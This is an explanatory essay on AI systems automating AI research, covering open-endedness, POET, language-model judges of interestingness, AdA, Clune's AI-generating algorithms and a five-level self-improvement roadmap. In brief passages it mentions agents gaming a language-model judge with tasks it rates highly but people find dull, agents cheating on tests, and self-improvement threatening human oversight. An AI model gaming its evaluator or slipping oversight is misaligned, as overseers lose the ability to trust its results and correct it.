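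The workshop suggested several signs to watch. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, that is evidence for the expanding pie. If a company dismisses junior engineers and hires more research scientists, it probably expects to automate engineering well before research. If it gives more of its computing to experiments designed by AI, it must trust the AI's judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes related measures, including how researchers spend their time and the share of research budgets spent on capital, such as computing, rather than people.

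Other signs the workshop singled out are models getting better at tasks that take people months, at "messy" tasks with unclear goals, and at learning new facts and skills on the job. Steady progress on all three would make it less plausible that humans will always be a bottleneck. The participants also wanted direct measurements of how fast training methods improve, which would help distinguish runaway progress from progress that fizzles out.

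Toner and colleagues warn that even good data may not settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software that somebody would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress can take it as a sign that progress is building, while sceptics can argue that the easy tasks are running out.

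The figures published since the workshop have this problem. Claude leads far more of Anthropic's research than it did at the start of 2026, and progress there has sped up. An explosion would begin like that, but so would a speedup that Amdahl's law will eventually limit. In the earlier example, a company that went from no automation to 80% would speed up to 3.6 times its original pace, and its growth figures would not show that the limit was 5.

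## Can the process keep producing new things, and is it a route to general intelligence?

The growth equation tracks how much a given set of chips can do, but not whether they do anything new. A process could speed up for years on one fixed goal, such as predicting text or winning at Go, and then stop near the best possible score. To keep improving, it would need new goals, and a person or machine would have to find ones worth pursuing. Whether machines can do that matters to a dispute about where machine-built AI leads. Some people expect it to lead to general intelligence, meaning roughly AI at least as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. Others think it mainly brings AI to more applications.

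### Searching faster or reaching further

A higher score can mean that an agent finds its old solutions more often, or that it can solve something it never could before. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two kinds of gain with a toy version of program repair. A program takes eight inputs, each true or false, and combines them in pairs, like a knockout tournament, until one answer is left. Each of its seven junctions is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true), and all of them start as AND. The repair agent changes junctions until the program matches a target on every possible input. It can build 3⁴ = 81 programs if it may edit only the four junctions in the first round, and 3⁷ = 2,187 if it may edit all seven.

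With all seven open, an agent that worked through a list of candidates without using earlier failures needed 1,094 checks on average. A second agent remembered each input on which a candidate had failed, skipped every later candidate that would also fail on it, and needed only about ten checks. This cut the number of checks about a hundredfold, but both agents could solve exactly the same 2,187 targets.

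Better search doesn't help an agent reach a target that its permitted edits can't produce. Suppose the program should output true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. The final junction combines the two halves, and an agent limited to the opening round can't change it from AND. If the last four inputs are all false, that half outputs false whichever junctions the agent picks, so the program outputs false even when the first four are all true. The agent can solve the problem only if it is allowed to edit the final junction.

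Real coding agents can write almost any program, so they rarely face this kind of limit in their code, but they usually can't change the test. Schmid points out that today's systems work best when an outside evaluator stays fixed, and that agents can edit a prompt, a tool or a piece of harness code but can't redefine success. A fixed test makes cheating harder, but it also means people still decide what counts as better.

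### When a system counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, from the point of view of a given observer, if its output is both novel and learnable. The observer sees items X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After the first t items, the observer predicts a later item X_T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The output is novel if

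for every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

so there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. It is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so seeing more of the output always makes the rest easier to predict.

A counter that moves up or down by one at each step, with equal probability, meets both conditions however long it runs. At step t, the observer's best guess for the counter's position at a later step T is its current position, and the expected squared error of that guess is T − t. After 10 steps, the expected squared error is 10 for step 20 and 40 for step 50, so the more distant future is harder to predict. After 15 steps, the error for step 20 has fallen to 5, so further observation improves the prediction.

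A television showing random static fails the novelty requirement. Once the observer has learned the odds of each pattern, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues add a variant in which someone keeps switching to an unrelated random channel. Each new channel may surprise the observer, but the output isn't learnable because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

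The counter also shows a weakness in the definition, because it meets the definition without producing anything most people would call a discovery. Hughes and colleagues leave that judgment to the observer, who measures error only on the features of interest. The definition therefore rules out noise but can't by itself distinguish discovery from aimless drift.

By this definition, a system can be open-ended without being general. AlphaGo is open-ended to human observers, but only within the game of Go. Its play surprised professionals, and it still found strategies that beat people after they had improved by studying it. Language models are general, but a model trained on a fixed dataset offers nothing new to an observer who has fully modelled that data. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is less clear-cut because developers keep retraining their models on new data. They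 think superhuman intelligence would have to be both general and open-ended.

### How POET invents its own problems

Most of the systems described so far work on problems that people supply. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built one that invents problems while it learns to solve them. The setting is a simulated two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the walker. POET starts with easy ground and repeats three operations:

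1. It makes small random changes to existing courses, which can add gaps, stumps or rougher ground, and keeps new courses that look difficult but learnable.
2. It trains each agent on its own course. The training method tries many slightly altered copies of the network and moves its weights towards the copies that did well.
3. It periodically tries agents on other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

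POET builds on an earlier algorithm that kept a new maze only if an existing agent could solve it, so mazes could get harder only through random drift. POET also keeps courses that no agent can complete yet, if training seems likely to help.

Some made-up scores show how the transfers work:

| | On flat ground | On low stumps | On wide gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trained on flat ground | 80 | 20 | 5 |
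| Agent trained on low stumps | 90 | 60 | 15 |
| Agent trained on wide gaps | 70 | 65 | 40 |

The agent trained on low stumps does better on flat ground than the agent trained there, perhaps because the stumps forced it to lift its feet. The agent trained on wide gaps likewise does better on the low stumps than the agent trained on them. On both courses, the better agent replaces the original and continues training. More training on flat ground alone might never have produced the gait learned on the stumps.

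The experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues took difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents on them from scratch. Those agents couldn't solve them, and neither could agents trained on gradually harder versions leading up to the same courses. The transfers were essential to POET's success. A useful intermediate step often doesn't resemble the final solution, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress will discard it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive for the same reason.

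POET's range of problems was narrow, though. People had chosen the kinds of obstacle and what counted as walking well, so the program produced new courses but not new goals. *Enhanced POET* (2020) also notes that the original version still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization, an old problem in the field.

### Using a language model to judge what is interesting

A program that invents problems can easily produce endless dull ones. An obstacle course with a stump one millimetre higher is new, but it teaches the walker almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues describe this as historically the field's main difficulty, because researchers had no good way to write down what makes a problem interesting.

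Language models offer a way round it, because they have learned from a huge amount of text what people find interesting. *OMNI* (2023) uses a model of human interest to select an agent's next tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to environments written as computer code, which can describe far more kinds of problem than a few settings for stumps and gaps. Voyager, another system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, plays the video game Minecraft. A language model suggests the next task, the agent revises its attempt until it works, and the system adds the result to a library of skills for later tasks, without ever changing the model's weights.

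Hughes and colleagues call such a judge a proxy observer because it stands in for the person who will eventually look at the results. A language model's judgments are based on what people have found interesting in the past, which may be a poor guide to ideas nobody has had yet. Agents might also learn to exploit the judge, as they do other scores, by producing tasks that it rates highly but people wouldn't find interesting. Its ratings are therefore worth checking against people's from time to time, but a judge that roughly matches human taste is still much better than random variation.

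### Where long runs level off

The best evidence on whether novelty levels off comes from AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. There are 25 billion task variants, and training focuses on the ones AdA can learn most from. AdA kept acquiring new abilities for a long time, but Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to plateau after about a month. They expect that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended.

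The variety of tasks evidently mattered more than their number, because 25 billion variants can still require only a limited set of skills. Larger agents and more tasks both helped AdA handle a wider range of environments, so its limits came partly from the agent and partly from the world. Hughes and colleagues predict that POET will stop producing new things for a similar reason, once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings allow.

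A richer world would postpone the plateau. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet, or simulators trained on video. But a richer world also makes success harder to score. A program can easily check whether a walker has fallen over, but not whether an agent has done something worthwhile on the internet. Natural evolution has produced new forms for more than a billion years, so such a process can continue for a very long time, but nobody has seen software do anything similar.

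AI research offers plenty of room for new discoveries, since there is no known limit on the number of possible programs. The tests and the cost of experiments are more likely to limit progress. For example, AIDE²'s progress may have slowed towards the end of its eight-day run, but the run was too short to show whether it had reached a limit.

### The case against a direct route to general intelligence

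People who doubt that machine-built AI leads directly to general intelligence argue that these searches optimise goals that people set, and that choosing the goals is the harder part. Zitong Yang told Schlak that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would split that into smaller tasks itself. Yang says today's models can't do this, so people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

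Better checking would solve only part of this problem. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Wang and colleagues make the related point that two agents competing at one fixed task, such as Go, will never learn to write poetry or invent mathematics.

Other sceptics doubt the significance of the evidence. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes two critics responding to Anthropic's June report on how much of the company's development work Claude does. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but isn't evidence of "a great leap". He expects AI to keep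 progressing, though not necessarily faster.

Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing days before the report, which gives some support to Riedl's suspicion. Giansiracusa was also right that the amount of code is weak evidence. But METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't depend on counting code. It makes the claim that AI is speeding up AI research much harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that the process leads to general intelligence.

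The argument about goals also has a weakness, because a system with a fixed goal can still acquire very general abilities. Models trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, which is a fixed goal, can write programs, translate and explain jokes. General intelligence may not require choosing one's own goals, since an engineer who can do any job a manager assigns is generally intelligent by most standards. Hughes and colleagues themselves define general intelligence as human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and argue that open-endedness is necessary for *superhuman* intelligence.

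### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The most developed argument for a direct route, Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), predates today's language-model agents. It contrasts two ways to produce general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and then some group has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. Clune doubts this will be easy, because the parts interact in unexpected ways and scientists advance their careers by publishing separate papers in small teams.

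On the other path, researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, which learns how to produce general AI. It needs three parts:

- a way to learn good architectures
- a way to learn good learning algorithms
- a way to generate effective environments to learn in

Clune, who also worked on POET, considered the generation of environments the hardest of these and the least studied.

In machine learning, learned solutions have often replaced hand-designed ones, which is one reason to expect this path to work. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let software learn how to combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let networks learn the whole task, and the results were better. Clune expects learned solutions to replace the hand-designed tools of machine learning too.

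The other reason is natural evolution. It started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind, so an unintelligent process can generate general intelligence. This doesn't show that anyone has enough computing power to run such a process. Clune acknowledged that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that nobody knew how to get the same result with much less. He thought this path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

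Seven years later, each of the three parts exists in some form. ASI-Arch designs architectures, with modest gains. AutoML-Zero rediscovered basic learning algorithms, but the agents in Epoch's test couldn't match a recent human method. Absolute Zero invents tasks for a model to train on, but only tasks that can be checked by running code. Nobody has combined strong versions of all three into one system that produces a generally capable model from scratch.

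The most general systems so far came from a mixture of Clune's two paths. People designed the transformer and the training process, and the models learned most of their abilities from text. This fits Clune's point that learned solutions outperform hand-designed ones. It also counts against the worry that the manual path would require engineers to assemble hundreds of separate modules, because training models to predict text at a large enough scale produced many abilities at once. Newer AI-generating algorithms start from these models, which are a much better starting point than random programs.

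Clune is now testing the idea commercially as a co-founder of Recursive. GV also lists Tim Rocktäschel, who helped write the definition of open-endedness, as a founder. In July 2026, Clune told Schlak that there was about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune compared its current state to image generation a decade earlier, when the pictures were poor but the remaining problems were mostly matters of refinement. A founder has reason to be optimistic, though 10% is a modest estimate for a company seeking investors.

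Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, told Schlak that the true leap will begin when AI can navigate the real world as well as a person can. Robots that can operate any machine could then build more robots. If he is right, software that only improves software would lack an important ability, which is acting in the physical world.

### Is research judgement one more skill to learn?

Anthropic accepts that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them, but suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. Models were once bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, but improved at both. Claude's suggestions for the next step in a research session also got better over five months, although they remained much worse than the researchers' strong choices.

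By Anthropic's own automated grading, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The goal of stopping the crashes was clear from the start. These tasks were open-ended because nobody knew the solution, but they did not require Claude to find a problem worth solving.

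Choosing goals is also harder to train than explaining jokes. A person can judge an explanation in seconds, whereas the value of a research question may take years to become clear. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress might then stall until somebody had a new idea comparable to the transformer. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has yet levelled off, but goal choice is one of the hardest abilities to measure.

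AI companies may be able to speed up without AI that can invent radical new ideas. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose forecast for 2028 came up earlier, wrote in *Import AI 455* in May 2026 that AI could not yet invent such ideas but might not have to, because most progress is incremental. As evidence against rapid progress, he noted that in the ten years since AlphaGo's Move 37, no equally striking machine insight had replaced it as the standard example. He expected AI to keep advancing itself without novel ideas, but more slowly.

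Anthropic also describes a future in which people keep choosing research directions while AI does nearly everything else, and says this is probably where current trends lead. It already has far more ideas and prototypes than its staff can pursue, and too few people who can tell which ones deserve attention. More machine-generated ideas would make that shortage worse.

### The five-level roadmap

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they hope self-improvement can help with the rising cost of developing advanced models. The roadmap sorts systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026):

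| Level | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next |
| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

DeepSeek's agent in RSI Arena did something close to Level 2 when it worked out from votes that its answers were too short. Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that proposes changes, seems closer to Level 5.

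The researchers placed 491 papers on this scale. About 75% were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5. Being at Level 5 doesn't mean a system gets better, because the levels only describe what it is allowed to change. The roadmap lists sustained gains across generations of models as an open problem. It identifies coding as the clearest route because tests give immediate feedback, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

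Even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, control the resources and veto releases. A system could therefore reach the top of the scale without ever choosing a goal. The roadmap is useful for describing self-improvement, but it is a poor measure of progress towards the kind of independence Yang has in mind.

Some researchers nevertheless see self-improvement as the way to general intelligence. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, calls it a critical pathway but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

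### Which premises 2026 has weakened

In RSI Arena, AI agents built general assistants, and voters rated the best one about level with Nvidia's after correction for length and style. The agents started from a pretrained model, so they didn't create general ability from nothing, but their work shows that machines can build more than narrow AI. That was reasonable to doubt when the best example was NASNet.

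It has also become difficult to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. In May, Clark could cite only modest results in mathematics. A team had a Gemini model try around 700 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the team considered one of them mildly interesting. By November, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, although people had posed them.

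The past year's evidence gives less support to the laboratories' optimism about judgement. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues were good at engineering but poor at choosing what to pursue. If judgement rose along with other abilities, the gap between their engineering and their choices should have been smaller. Two papers are too few to rule out rapid improvement in newer models, but so far judgement seems to be lagging.

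Machine-built AI can matter even if it isn't a direct route to general intelligence. If people choose the goals and agents do most of the work, each generation of models can still become more general, and METR's estimate suggests that this arrangement is already speeding up work at Anthropic. The sceptics' claim is strongest for a process that runs without people. To test it, researchers could give an agent a budget and no question, then see whether experts choose to build on the resulting work without knowing where it came from. Neither experiment measured this, because Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question and Epoch gave its agents a target.
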